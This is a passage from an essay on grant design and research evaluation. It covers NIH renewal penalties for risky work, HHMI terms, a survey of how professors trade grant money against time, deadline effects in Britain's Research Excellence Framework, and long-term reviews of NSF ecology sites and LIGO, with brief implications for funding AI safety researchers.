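| Extreme outcomes | Its most and least cited papers are far apart | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later authors cite one of its papers but ignore that paper's sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Its keyword pairs are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Its keyword pairs appear in no comparable NIH-funded proposal | 4.0 points lower |

These differences remain after adjusting for the investigator's age, citations and past funding, the institution's NIH funding, the review panel, the year and the length of the grant. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers shrinks some of them. The penalty didn't fade at a second or third renewal, and it applied even to scientists who had told the NIH in their original proposal that they would change direction. The most disruptive grants were an exception to the general pattern, doing better at renewal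 than those just below them in disruptiveness.

Novel work, by contrast, won renewal more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt call work novel if it combines keywords first combined in a biomedical paper within the past three years. They illustrate the difference between novelty and risk with two discoveries. The idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was new and contradicted medical opinion, but its proponents could test it fairly easily. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours recruit blood vessels was unpopular and also technically difficult, and few scientists followed it up for more than a decade. By then it might no longer have counted as novel. Reviewers who sincerely want new ideas can therefore still reject those that take a long time to develop.

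Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that the NIH penalizes risk too heavily, though some penalty may be sensible. First, on most measures the penalty was larger for new investigators and new fields, where reviewers know least and so should be most willing to experiment. It was smaller for members of the national academies, although the data included few of them. Second, among renewed grants, inventors cited the riskier work more often in their patents, which suggests that risky proposals had to meet a higher standard.

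Neither argument is conclusive. The patent result concerns the average renewed grant, which may have been much better than the next one on the list. That result reverses on the extreme-outcomes measure when adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity. The greater penalty in novel fields is clear for pivoting and standing out but not for the other two measures.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also describe their results as correlations. A researcher who has moved to a new subject might prefer to apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and that choice would look like a penalty in these data. But the data leave out grants that produced no papers and proposals that were never funded, so the full penalty could be larger than they measured. Azoulay and Greenblatt cannot tell how many of the grants that ended would have succeeded, so they cannot count the ones that were wrongly stopped.

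### Recent terms

The NIH is now less of a short-term funder than the 2009 paper might suggest. Nintil reports that fewer than one in ten R01s now run for three years or less. The agency also supports some investigators for longer, through awards such as the Outstanding Investigator Award, but most researchers still compete for project grants. In 2021 the NIH reviewed nearly 38,000 applications for R01s and similar grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate that its special programmes for high-risk research made 106 awards that year, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number of R01-type awards.

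HHMI has lengthened its investigators' terms from five years to seven. The American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) reported the change when HHMI chose 19 investigators from 675 eligible applicants and gave them all seven-year terms with about $8M each. In the 2024 round, 26 of almost 1,000 applicants won about $11M each over seven years, according to MIT (2024). HHMI still offers seven-year terms in 2026, with no limit on renewals. Its scientific leaders decide whether to renew after a panel has assessed the work, as UT Dallas' *Investigator Program* explains. MIT said in 2024 that the competition took place every three years, but UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* now lists it as every five, so a scientist who narrowly misses may have a long wait.

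HHMI uses something closer to a stage gate for younger scientists. Its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars receive five years of support, and five more if they pass a midpoint evaluation.

HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, a policy last reviewed in October 2025, keeps the two extra years of funding after an unsuccessful review, with the laboratory's budget at its previous level. An investigator who has passed two reviews may ask for up to five final years instead of facing another. In the policy's example, a term starts in September 2025 and ends in August 2032, with a review in November 2031. The investigator would have a little over six years before the review, and if it went badly, HHMI would keep paying until August 2034. That is almost three years' notice, compared with the four months Ruth would have had on her three-year grant.

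## What professors say longer grants would change

When HHMI lengthened its terms from five years to seven, it said the extra stability would let scientists take more risks. The comparison with the NIH cannot confirm this, because HHMI's investigators also had more money and gentler reviews.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the effect of money from that of time by asking professors about hypothetical grants with randomly varied amounts and lengths. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. In May 2026, the page *Kyle Roy Myers* on RePEc, an index of economics research, listed it only as the 2023 preprint.

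### The professors and the grants they know

The answers come from a larger survey, which *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) describes in full. The team emailed a random half of the professors it could find at about 150 American universities with large research budgets. Of the 131,672 emailed, 3.3 per cent completed the survey. Myers and Tham kept the 4,175 respondents who did at least some research. These professors came from every major field, including 1,165 in medicine and 786 in the humanities. Some 59 per cent had tenure and another 22 per cent were working towards it. The rest held posts that don't lead to tenure.

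With so few replies, the professors who answered may differ from those who didn't. Research budgets at the respondents' universities were only about 5 per cent smaller than at the non-respondents'. Myers and Tham also varied the reminders and small rewards at random, which moved the completion rate from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent, and used this variation to check whether harder-to-reach professors gave different answers. They found little evidence of a difference, though professors who ignore every reminder could still be unusual.

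Few respondents have probably had much experience with very long grants. Myers and Tham examined 222,041 grants that American funders made to the same universities between 2000 and 2012. The median grant was $300,000 over three years, and grants longer than six years were very rare. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of the grants were both longer than six years and smaller than $1M. The count excludes awards above $2M, so it would not include appointments as large as HHMI's recent ones.

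Funders may have good reasons to keep grants short. Myers and Tham suggest that some prefer to pay in stages and learn about a project as it goes. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser also favour this approach in *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024). Other funders may be following rules, such as the NIH's five-year limit on a single period of funding.

### An unexpected grant

Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2M, to spend on any research over two to ten years. A computer picked the amount and the length separately. The professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

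The table shows how often professors chose each change. The other columns show the effect, in percentage points, of doubling a grant's length, its money or both, converted from the paper's estimates.

| Change | Chosen by | Twice the time | Twice the money | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
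| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 | −5.6 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The clearest effect of a longer grant is that fewer professors choose to work faster. Myers and Tham found no significant difference between groups in this effect. They take this decline as a sign that scientists race partly to secure resources. A more mundane explanation is that professors who have just been told their money will last ten years see little reason to name speed as its main benefit.

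Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects. They also seemed to reduce professors' interest in new directions, although that estimate is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the ten effects tested. By contrast, the well-funded investigators in the HHMI study changed subject more than their peers. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may depend on scarce help, such as a suitable postdoctoral researcher, which makes it hard to spend a large grant on them quickly.

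In the "twice the time" column, the total amount stays the same, so the average annual budget is halved. Most people who ask for longer grants want the annual budget to stay the same, which is closer to the last column. Even there, the share choosing riskier projects rises by only two points.

Funders rarely double the size or length of a grant. Myers and Tham consider changes of 15 to 30 per cent realistic, and these would shift the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. A shift of about ten points would take a difference of roughly $2M in size, eight years in length, or both.

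### Tenure and the next deadline

The average effect on risk is small, but it differs between professors with and without tenure. In one of the paper's models, doubling the length of the grant makes tenured professors about 3 points more likely to choose riskier projects and untenured professors about 4 points less likely. Everyone had to pick exactly two changes, so untenured professors may have dropped riskier projects in favor of another use for the extra time, rather than because a longer grant made them more afraid of risk.

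By the same estimates, HHMI's own change from five years to seven might make tenured professors about 1.4 points more likely to choose riskier projects.

Myers and Tham suspect that professors without tenure face other judgements too soon for the length of a grant to matter. On average, those working towards tenure were about two and a half years from the decision. Those outside the tenure system had contracts of about the same length, and longer grants affected their interest in risk even less than other professors'. If a university will decide in 30 months whether to keep a professor, getting a six-year grant instead of a three-year one does not postpone the decision that worries her most.

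This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't prove it, because the computer randomly assigned the grants but not tenure. Tenured professors also tend to have established reputations and better-equipped laboratories, which Myers and Tham mention as possible explanations alongside job security. People who enjoy risk may also be more or less likely to get tenure.

### The price of another year

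Next, Myers and Tham asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. In their scenario, an anonymous donor offers two grants, one lasting two to five years and the other six to ten. The professor sees the amount of the shorter grant and names the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. Any money left at the end of either grant is lost. On average, the shorter grant was $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors found $607,000 over eight years equally attractive, so they would give up about $175,000 for four and a half more years.

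To generalise from these answers, Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant to a professor is

*v* = α *A*^γ *D*^(1−γ)

where *A* is the total amount, *D* is the length in years and α is how much that professor values grants in general. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the importance of money relative to time. Myers and Tham estimate it at 0.77, or roughly 0.8. At 0.8, a 1 per cent increase in money raises the value by 0.8 per cent and a 1 per cent increase in time raises it by only 0.2 per cent, so money counts four times as much.

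The price of time follows from asking how much money a professor could lose, in exchange for slightly more time, without any change in *v*. For small changes, the two effects cancel when

γ(d*A*/*A*) + (1 − γ)(d*D*/*D*) = 0

Rearranging gives the amount of money worth giving up per extra year:

−d*A*/d*D* = ((1 − γ)/γ)(*A*/*D*)

If γ is 0.8, the first fraction is a quarter. The second fraction is the grant's annual budget, so an extra year is worth about a quarter of that budget. For the median real grant of $300,000 over three years, that is $25,000.

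Myers and Tham's own figure of about $50,000 is for a much larger grant, the average shorter grant in their experiment. Its budget is about $223,000 a year, a quarter of which is $56,000. They also price a whole extra year, from 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the price falls a little as the grant gets longer and smaller. The full year costs about $48,000 with γ at 0.8, and about $57,000 with the unrounded estimate of γ, which is the figure in their main results. By the same calculation, a full fourth year of the median grant costs about $21,000.

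These figures assume that an extra year brings no extra money. By the formula, $300,000 over three years is worth the same as about $252,000 over six, which cuts the annual budget from $100,000 to $42,000. Many professors could manage this, since their university pays most of their salary and they have other grants. On average, the respondents already had about $431,000 in guaranteed research money for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. A researcher who lives on the grant could not manage on so little and would want six years at the full annual rate, which by the formula is worth twice the original grant. The small amount of money that professors would give up for more time is therefore not an argument against longer grants that keep paying the same amount each year.

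Professors in the humanities would give up about $66,000 for an extra year on the average shorter grant, compared with $53,000 in the natural sciences. This fits Myers and Tham's theory that people whose work needs less money gain more from extra time, and it suggests that a mathematician might accept a smaller grant in return for a longer one. Tenure made little difference to how much professors would give up.

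The evidence on fundraising is less consistent. In the paper, professors who raise money less efficiently care more about time. But conference slides from five months earlier, also titled *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Tham and Myers, 2023), listed less effective fundraisers among those with the strongest preference for money.

### From answers to behaviour

In 2015 the NIH introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which made a similar trade. It lasted about 30 per cent longer than ordinary project grants and paid 10 to 20 per cent less in total. By the formula, the average professor would give up only about 7 per cent of the money for that much extra time. But MIRA also promised more flexibility and less paperwork. Reactions were mixed. Tham and Myers quote one scientist who could now promise jobs to new postdocs late in a grant, because the budget was unlikely to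 vanish all at once. Others feared having to lay people off.

Myers and Tham predict that receiving a MIRA instead of an ordinary grant would change the share of professors choosing any given strategy by about one percentage point. They think grant length matters more through its effect on who applies, since professors differ in how much they value time. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey supports it only indirectly, because nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to apply.

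The imaginary grant arrives unexpectedly, so the professor has not spent months choosing a topic that a panel would approve. This limits what we can learn from the survey about the anticipation effect. Myers and Tham also did not tell respondents what would happen when the money ran out, so the survey does not test Manso's idea of tolerating early failure.

Professors are also reporting intentions, and ticking "riskier projects" on a form commits them to nothing. They may overstate their willingness to take risks, or fail to foresee what they would try once they had several secure years. A single extra grant would also leave the rest of a career unchanged, since tenure committees would still count papers and rivals on three-year grants would still publish quickly. If every funder moved to seven-year terms, those expectations might change too, and the effect could be much larger than one or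 two points. Myers and Tham acknowledge that they rely on stated preferences, and hope their results will encourage funders to run experiments with real grants.

### Researchers without permanent posts

The survey included only people at universities, so applying it to AI safety researchers is an inference. That inference seems safest for researchers on fixed-term university contracts. Suppose Ruth, the mathematician, has a two-year contract and wins a seven-year grant that pays for travel and an assistant but not for her own post. She still needs something to show her department before the end of year two, so she will probably choose problems that can produce it by then.

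The inference is much weaker for an independent researcher who lives on a grant, because the funder's renewal decision also determines whether she keeps her job. A longer grant would postpone that decision, so it might encourage risk more than it did among the untenured professors. Some pressure would remain if she expects to look for a university or company job afterwards, because she may want publications that a future employer will recognise.

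A funder that wants to encourage slow work should therefore find out when the applicant's job will next be reviewed. If her employer will review it before the funder reviews the grant, the funder may help more by paying her salary for the full grant term, provided the employer extends her contract to match, than by adding years to the research budget.

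## Publication deadlines in Britain's national research assessment

Every several years, panels of academics grade the research that each British university has published, and public funding bodies use the grades to share out money. No grant funder controls this review, which has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since 2014 and replaced the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE). The panels judge finished work and do not renew or end projects, and everyone knows the closing date years ahead, so the REF is a good place to look for the effect of a deadline on its own.

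### How the assessment works

British universities compete for project grants and also receive block funding for research, which they can spend as they see fit. Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues (2018), in *Review of the Research Excellence Framework*, trace the national assessments to 1982, when some universities lost up to 30 per cent of their block funding. The universities complained that the cuts lacked transparency and favoured the traditional elite. Panels began grading published research in 1986, and from 1992 such grades determined how about 90 per cent of the block funding was allocated. The next Research Excellence Framework (REF) will direct about £2 billion a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*.

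Each exercise covers work published within a fixed window, and a new window opens as soon as the last one closes. A paper published on 31 December 2007 counted towards the 2008 RAE, while one published the next day counted towards REF 2014, whose window ran to the end of 2013. A paper that missed the deadline could still count in the next exercise, but the university had one fewer to submit in the current one. This mattered to anyone who was short of papers. *Could revamped REF rules help researcher career development?*, in Research Professional News, describes the rule of four outputs per researcher that still applied in REF 2014.

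The money goes to universities, so researchers feel the pressure through their employers. Arnold and colleagues report that many academics say their university threatens their careers if they do badly in the REF. One possible sanction is a move to a teaching-only contract, which can end someone's research even though the REF never cancels a project.

### Papers on either side of the deadline

Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues examined 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (2023). They compared papers published just before the deadlines of four assessment exercises (1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014) with papers published just after. Research subjects and methods change little in a year, so a sudden difference at the deadline is hard to attribute to a general trend.

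The early version of the study, from 2017, relied mainly on the roughly 400,000 outputs that universities had submitted to the 2008 and 2014 exercises, and used data on total UK output as a further check. It focused on a single deadline, at the end of 2007. People still quote its results, which Times Higher Education reported in *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018). Groen-Xu gives the published study's main figures in *The REF is ruining UK research* (2023), an article with the chemist Peter Coveney.

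| Before the deadline, compared with after | Early version | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| All UK journal papers | – | 4% more |
| Work submitted for assessment | 35% more | 29% more journal papers, 60% more books |
| Citations to all UK papers | – | 5% fewer over five years |
| Citations to submitted papers | 12% fewer | 16% gap |
| Citation half-life of the journals | – | 9% lower |

The 16 per cent figure is ambiguously worded, but Groen-Xu and Coveney seem to mean that the citation gap was wider among submitted papers.

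A journal's citation half-life is the age at which half its citations go to newer articles and half to older ones. A 9 per cent reduction in a ten-year half-life is about 11 months. Because the half-life describes journals, the reduction suggests a shift towards faster-moving topics but does not show how long any particular paper stayed useful. Queen Mary University of London's press release, *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*, adds that papers from before the deadline stopped attracting citations sooner and were more likely to be retracted, but it does not give the size of either difference.

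If the 4 per cent and 29 per cent figures applied to the same years, a journal paper published just before the deadline was about 24 per cent more likely to be submitted than one published just after. Most of the surge in submissions would then come from universities choosing recent papers rather than from researchers writing more.

### Did universities just choose differently?

Steven Hill, who was head of research policy at the Higher Education Funding Council for England, one of the bodies that ran the REF, made a similar objection to the early version in Times Higher Education. He pointed out that universities chose among their 2007 papers in 2007, when hardly anyone had had time to cite them, but chose among their 2008 papers in 2013, when they could pick the ones that had become popular. The 2008 selection would therefore have more citations even if the two years' work had been equally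 good.

Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication of lower quality* (2018), replied that papers from before the deadline had also appeared in less-cited journals, and that authors know a journal's standing when they send a paper there. This only partly answers Hill, because a university that picks its most cited papers will probably also pick more from leading journals. They also replied that journal quality varied more after the deadline, whereas under Hill's account it should have varied more before it, when universities knew less about what they were choosing. Finally, they argued that universities looking for well-cited papers would have submitted more from the early years of each window, but universities were much more likely to submit papers from just before the deadline. That shows citations were not the main reason for choosing papers,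 though they could still have influenced which older papers universities picked.

The published study deals with the problem better because its citation figures also include papers that universities never submitted. Hill's selection effect may well explain why the citation gap is larger among submitted papers, but it cannot explain a 5 per cent gap among all UK papers.

Hill also doubted that total output had changed, since the UK's share of world publications fluctuated with the assessments only in low-impact journals. But rushed papers would be most likely to end up in those journals. Groen-Xu and colleagues added that no other country's share changed so abruptly around the British deadlines.

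### The same papers on different dates

Researchers might also have written the same papers with or without the REF, and only changed when some of them were published. Moving a few papers is enough to make the yearly totals differ. Suppose a group of departments would normally publish 100 papers in each of two years. If researchers bring two papers forward across the deadline, the totals become 102 and 98, a difference of 4 per cent, although they have written no more papers than before.

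The citation gap is harder to produce this way, though not impossible. Even if nobody ever cites those two papers, the average falls to 9.8 citations before the deadline and rises to 10.2 after it, a gap of about 4 per cent compared with the published 5 per cent. Most hurried papers presumably get some citations, which would make the gap smaller.

But authors may also hold papers back. A researcher who already had four strong papers in 2007 gained little from publishing a fifth before the deadline, and could save it for the next exercise. Suppose that authors bring forward three papers with five citations each and delay one with 30. There are still 102 papers before the deadline and 98 after, but the earlier papers now have about 7 per cent fewer citations on average than the later ones. Delaying the highly cited paper would also make quality vary more after the deadline, which Groen-Xu and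 colleagues interpret as a possible sign of more novel research. However, few scientists like to delay a good result when a rival might publish it first.

Publishing earlier to meet a deadline can still do harm, because an author who needed another six months to check the work may publish a weaker version. The higher rate of retractions is consistent with this. For long-horizon research, the larger worry is the anticipation effect, in which researchers avoid slow projects altogether because of the deadline. Comparing published papers gives little direct evidence of this effect, because the comparison leaves out projects that were never started.

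The evidence that deadlines influence the choice of topic is mainly testimony. Academics at leading universities told Groen-Xu and Coveney that their institutions discouraged research in new areas because results "would take too long for the next REF". Arnold and colleagues also found evidence that the REF leads research managers to prefer low-risk work with early results. They attribute the problem to how universities respond to the REF, not to how its panels grade.

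According to the early version, the rush was stronger in departments that depended less on REF money, which complicates the financial explanation. Reputation and promotion may matter more to researchers than the block grant does.

### Years spent abroad

Groen-Xu and colleagues also looked at researchers who had worked both in Britain and elsewhere. In the Queen Mary University of London release, Groen-Xu says the same people publish more steadily in years they spend outside the UK.

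This makes it less likely that these researchers have a natural rhythm that happens to match the British deadlines. If the rhythm came from their personality or usual way of working, it should have continued when they went abroad. This approach also avoids comparing British researchers with foreign ones, who may differ from them in many ways.

Evidence from researchers who move abroad can't show whether the REF changed their research or only their publication dates. A researcher in Munich has no reason to hurry a paper out before a British deadline, so her output would be steadier there in either case. Moving abroad also changes more than the deadline. She may have a different job, with less teaching or a larger laboratory, and many other countries have assessments of their own. People who change countries may also behave differently from those who stay.

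### The case for keeping the REF

Comparing papers published before and after a deadline cannot show whether British research would be better without deadlines. Quality might dip before each deadline and recover afterwards, yet still be higher on average than it would be with no assessment.

Arnold and colleagues note that citations to British research were in relative decline when the assessments began, and that the trend reversed after the 1989 exercise. They think the assessments probably helped, but found no solid statistical evidence for it. Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared business and economics research at British and American universities. Dementia Researcher (2023) reports that output rose in Britain relative to the United States, but productivity did not. City St George's' *Research Excellence Framework significantly increases UK university output but not efficiency* (2023)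 adds that the increase was generally greater at members of the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities.

The REF also gives universities a reason to deal with research that has stopped producing anything. In a comment on Groen-Xu and Coveney's article, a reader who had worked on Australia's equivalent said the exercise removed the weakest performers and made hiring more careful. The reader thought that most of the benefit came from the initial shock and that later rounds were not worthwhile. This is one person's recollection, but it raises the possibility that the first assessment is more useful than later ones.

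Groen-Xu has become more critical. In 2018 she and her colleagues agreed with Hill that their results should not cause concern about the REF, and warned that science without assessment might do worse. They expected looser quotas for individual researchers to reduce the rush. In 2023 she and Coveney called the extra scrutiny "clearly counter-productive".

### A different cycle for each field

Groen-Xu and colleagues recommend matching the cycle's length to the field. In the early version, the rush was greatest in slower subjects such as history. Groen-Xu thinks that a five-yearly review may make little difference to computer scientists but can seriously disrupt people whose projects take longer. She also thinks it is risky to wait too long between reviews, because researchers may slacken or cling to ambitious projects that have failed.

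Some simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a project takes *k* years, the deadlines are *N* years apart, and the researcher is equally likely to start at any point in the cycle. If *k* is less than *N*, the chance of finishing before the next deadline is

1 − *k*/*N*

If deadlines fall every seven years, a two-year project started at a random time has a 71 per cent chance of finishing before the next one, and a five-year project has a 29 per cent chance. With a ten-year cycle, these chances rise to 80 and 50 per cent. The five-year project gains 21 percentage points, while the two-year project gains only 9 and waits three more years for the panels to review it.

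The London School of Economics (LSE) lengthened the cycle for individual careers by moving its tenure review, the main decision on whether to keep an academic permanently, from five years to seven. Groen-Xu and colleagues expected this to help departments with longer research cycles, but they reported no results. The LSE made the change in every department rather than varying the schedule by field.

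Varying the schedule by subject would also cause difficulties. If historians had a review every ten years and computer scientists every five, the funding bodies would have to divide one budget using grades of different ages. Subjects also include both quick and slow work. If Ruth, the mathematician working on unfinished calculations, moved to a computer science department, a schedule based on her department would put her on a short cycle because her colleagues work quickly.

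### The 2029 exercise

The publication window for the next REF runs from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2028, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Contribution to Knowledge and understanding*. This is a year longer than the window for REF 2021. Universities must submit an average of 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher, according to Ulster University, the same as in 2021. The last column of the table divides the length of the window by the number of outputs.

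| Exercise | Publication window | Outputs per researcher | One output every |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF 2014 | 2008–2013 | 4 | 18 months |
| REF 2021 | 2014–2020 | 2.5 on average | 34 months |
| REF 2029 | 2021–2028 | 2.5 on average | 38 months |

The lower quota has done more than the longer window to reduce the pressure. Because the quota of 2.5 is an average, a department can also cover for a colleague who is writing one long book, if others have extra papers. The British International Studies Association (BISA) reports a suggested maximum of five outputs per person and a five-year allowance that lets long-form work count, within limits, when its author changes university.

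Under the official timetable for REF 2029, the submission deadline is 24 November 2028 and results are due in December 2029. The funding bodies paused work on the criteria in September 2025 and resumed it that December, but they kept the same deadline, which still applies to all fields.

The funding bodies postponed the exercise, originally due in 2028, by a year because the new rules would be complicated for universities to put into practice, as Chemistry World reported. They were not trying to encourage slower research. They announced the change in December 2023, almost three years into the window, too late to influence anyone who had already chosen a shorter project to meet the original deadline.

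## Decades-long science under regular review: ecology sites and LIGO

British historians and computer scientists face the same deadline, although their projects take very different lengths of time. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields of science and engineering, has supported two programmes that take longer than either group's projects. One studies how ecosystems change over decades. The other, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), made its first detection 36 years after the NSF began paying for the research at the two universities that built it. Outside experts reviewed both programmes regularly, which suggests that review does not in itself ruin slow work.

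### A visit or a renewal every three years

The NSF set up the Long-Term Ecological Research (LTER) programme in 1980 for questions that short studies cannot answer. At each site, such as a forest, a coral reef or a city, a team takes the same measurements year after year. Every site covers five core subjects, including plant growth, the movement of nutrients and the frequency of disturbances. *How LTER Site Communities Can Address Major Environmental Challenges* (Swanson, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme roughly doubled grant length, from two or three years to five or six.

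NSF rules (2023) allow an ecology site to receive up to $1,275,000 a year for up to six years and then apply again. Only the institution that holds the award may apply to renew it. The application lists the site's ten most significant papers from the past six years and every dataset it has made public. The NSF expects data to be public within two years of collection.

Reviewers also visit each site around the middle of its award. According to a 2005 description by Michelle Kelleher, a science assistant at the NSF, a visiting team had five members and a renewal panel had about twelve. A minority of each came from LTER sites with no stake in the decision. Visits took place in odd years and renewal panels in even years, so a site in good standing had either a visit or a renewal review every three years.

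Baltimore Ecosystem Study's *Preparing for the BES Mid-Term Review*, a notice to scientists at an urban LTER site, includes the instructions for one visit. A copy, Baltimore Ecosystem Study's *NSF Review Criteria* (2013), dates from April of that year. The NSF asked the reviewers whether the site was meeting its goals on time, collecting its core data, sharing them, managing itself well and doing research at the leading edge of ecology. It attached no funding decision to the visit and told the reviewers that proposing major changes of direction was not their role.

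The advice still matters, because the report stays on the site's file and the NSF requires renewal applicants to explain how they responded to it. But the site has nearly three years to respond, while Ruth, the mathematician with the three-year grant, has seven months between hearing from her reviewers and applying for renewal. The visits can also help the scientists. One told the LTER Network's newsletter that a review had led his group to exchange far more information than its annual meeting did.

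A site can lose its funding at renewal. Kelleher explains that if the panel rejects a site's proposal, the site goes on probation for two years and must submit a new proposal to get the remaining four years of funding. If the panel rejects that proposal too, the site closes.

The LTER Network rarely loses a site. Its timeline shows 26 sites in 2026 and seven that have left permanently, starting with Okefenokee and Illinois Rivers in 1988. An eighth, Sevilleta, lost its funding and later returned. Together the sites have run for nearly 1,000 years, or about 160 six-year terms, so the programme has lost a site about once every 20 terms. By contrast, more than half of NIH grant cycles end without a renewal. LTER reviews may do little harm to slow research partly because they seldom stop it.

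The reviews have become riskier for sites, however. Jones and Nelson (2021), in *Long-Term Dynamics of the LTER Program*, found that the NSF put sites on probation at a higher rate in the 2010s. They report no closures between 1990 and 2010, though the timeline includes one withdrawal in 1993. Since 2014, five sites, counting Sevilleta, have lost their funding, or about one for every ten terms that came up for renewal.

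### Acid rain and the recovery from it

Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, shows why ecologists want such long records. The US Forest Service began measuring its streams in 1956, and in 1963 a group of scientists began tracking the chemicals entering and leaving the forest. They made the first reported observations of acid rain in North America. Swanson and colleagues point out that identifying acid rain did not require long-term research. The long record did allow scientists to follow the pollution through soil, streams and lakes, and then watch the ecosystem recover as new laws reduced emissions. No experiment could have shown that recovery in six years, because it took decades.

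A simple statistical model shows how much the extra years help. Suppose that scientists measure a stream once a year, that its chemistry changes at a steady rate, and that random variation from year to year has a standard deviation of σ. After *n* years, the standard error of the estimated trend is

σ √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

If the true trend is 0.1σ per year, the standard error after six years is 0.24σ, more than twice the trend. After 24 years it is 0.03σ, less than a third of the trend. In real measurements, one unusual year often affects the next, so detecting the trend may take longer.

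A reviewer who visits in year three therefore cannot tell whether the stream is recovering, but she can check whether the team has taken every sample and used the same method each time. That check is useful long before there is a result, because each good year of data brings the answer closer.

Hubbard Brook is weaker evidence for long grants than it first appears. It ran on a series of short grants for its first two decades and joined the LTER programme only in the late 1980s. Those short grants paid for much of the work that the NSF used to justify starting the programme. A long record can survive on short grants if funders keep renewing them, although records from other forests may not have survived those years.

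### Sevilleta's lost renewal

Nearly everything that can happen to an LTER site has happened at Sevilleta, a wildlife refuge in New Mexico where desert meets grassland. The dates below come mainly from Sevilleta LTER's list of awards and the network's timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | The NSF selects Sevilleta as a site |
| 1988–2012 | Four awards, each lasting about six years |
| 2013–2014 | A short award, probably for probation |
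| 2014 | The NSF refuses to renew the site |
| 2014–2018 | A further award keeps it open |
| 2016 | Sevilleta submits a new proposal |
| 2018–2024 | A full award |
| January 2025 | Renewal for another six years |

Scott Collins, who led Sevilleta in 2014, was chairing the LTER Network when the site lost its funding. He had also managed the LTER programme at the NSF and been president of the Ecological Society of America. The network called the decision "a devastating loss" and began meeting with the NSF about how sites could write better proposals.

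The NSF gave Sevilleta three years to wind down. During that time, the NSF's *Long-Term Ecological Research (LTER) New Site Competition* invited bids for three new sites, with full proposals due in August 2016. Sevilleta LTER lists a preliminary and a full proposal from that year, so it probably returned through this competition. The University of New Mexico's *Sevilleta LTER receives renewed NSF funding for $7.65 million* (2025) announced the latest renewal, which works out at $1,275,000 a year, the most the NSF allows.

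The refusal may have been a mistake that the NSF corrected, or it may have pushed the team to write a better plan. Either way, the slow wind-down made the return much easier. If the money had stopped in 2014, the site might have had a gap of several years in its measurements and no staff left to write a proposal.

### LIGO's years without a detection

LIGO looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts when massive objects accelerate. It has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, each with two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, and laser light reveals the difference. A wave that changes lengths by one part in 10²¹ alters a four-kilometre arm by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, several hundred times smaller than the width of a proton.

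| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | The NSF funds detector research at Caltech and MIT |
| 1990 | The NSF's governing board approves construction |
| 1994 | A new director takes over and construction begins |
| 2002 | The detectors start their first scientific run |
| 2005 | They reach the sensitivity their designers promised |
| 2010 | They shut down for an upgrade, having detected nothing |
| 2015 | The upgraded detectors record two black holes merging |

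By then the NSF had spent about $1.1 billion on LIGO over four decades. Many astronomers had opposed the project, partly because they feared it would take money from telescopes that were certain to see something.

LIGO came closest to failure before construction began. The physicists Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss ran it jointly at first but struggled to agree on decisions. Under pressure from the NSF, the universities appointed a single director, Rochus Vogt, in 1987. He secured approval to build, but he and Drever fell out, and Drever was off the project by 1992. NSF reviews also found weaknesses in the management and the technical plans. The agency withheld money and in 1993 froze spending.

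Barry Barish, who had run large physics experiments, replaced Vogt in 1994. He hired more engineers and presented a new plan that cost about 40 per cent more, with roughly $290 million for construction. The NSF treated the management as a separate problem from the physics, and paid more once Barish had fixed it, rather than taking the crisis as proof that gravitational-wave detection was hopeless. Outside scrutiny probably saved the research, since the old arrangements might well have produced no working detector.

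Panels of outside experts reviewed LIGO regularly, at least once a year during construction. They could judge progress without a detection by comparing spending with the budget, checking whether kilometres of steel tube held a vacuum, and asking whether the builders had met their schedule. Once the detectors were running, reviewers could also compare the measured noise at each frequency with the level in the design.

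Sensitivity was an especially good measure because it had a known relation to the final aim of detecting gravitational waves. A detector that can sense the same kind of event from *k* times as far away covers *k*³ times the volume, so it should record such events *k*³ times as often if they are spread evenly. The 2015 detectors could sense events three to four times as far away as the original detectors could, so they covered about 27 to 64 times the volume.

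Nobody knew beforehand how often suitable events occurred, so even perfect engineering didn't guarantee a detection. Barish had allowed for this by planning two stages. The first detectors would prove the technology and might find something, and the upgraded ones would have a much better chance. In 2010, a review panel could have confirmed that the detectors had reached their promised sensitivity, but demanding a gravitational wave by then would have ended the project five years too soon.

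### Could AI safety researchers be judged this way?

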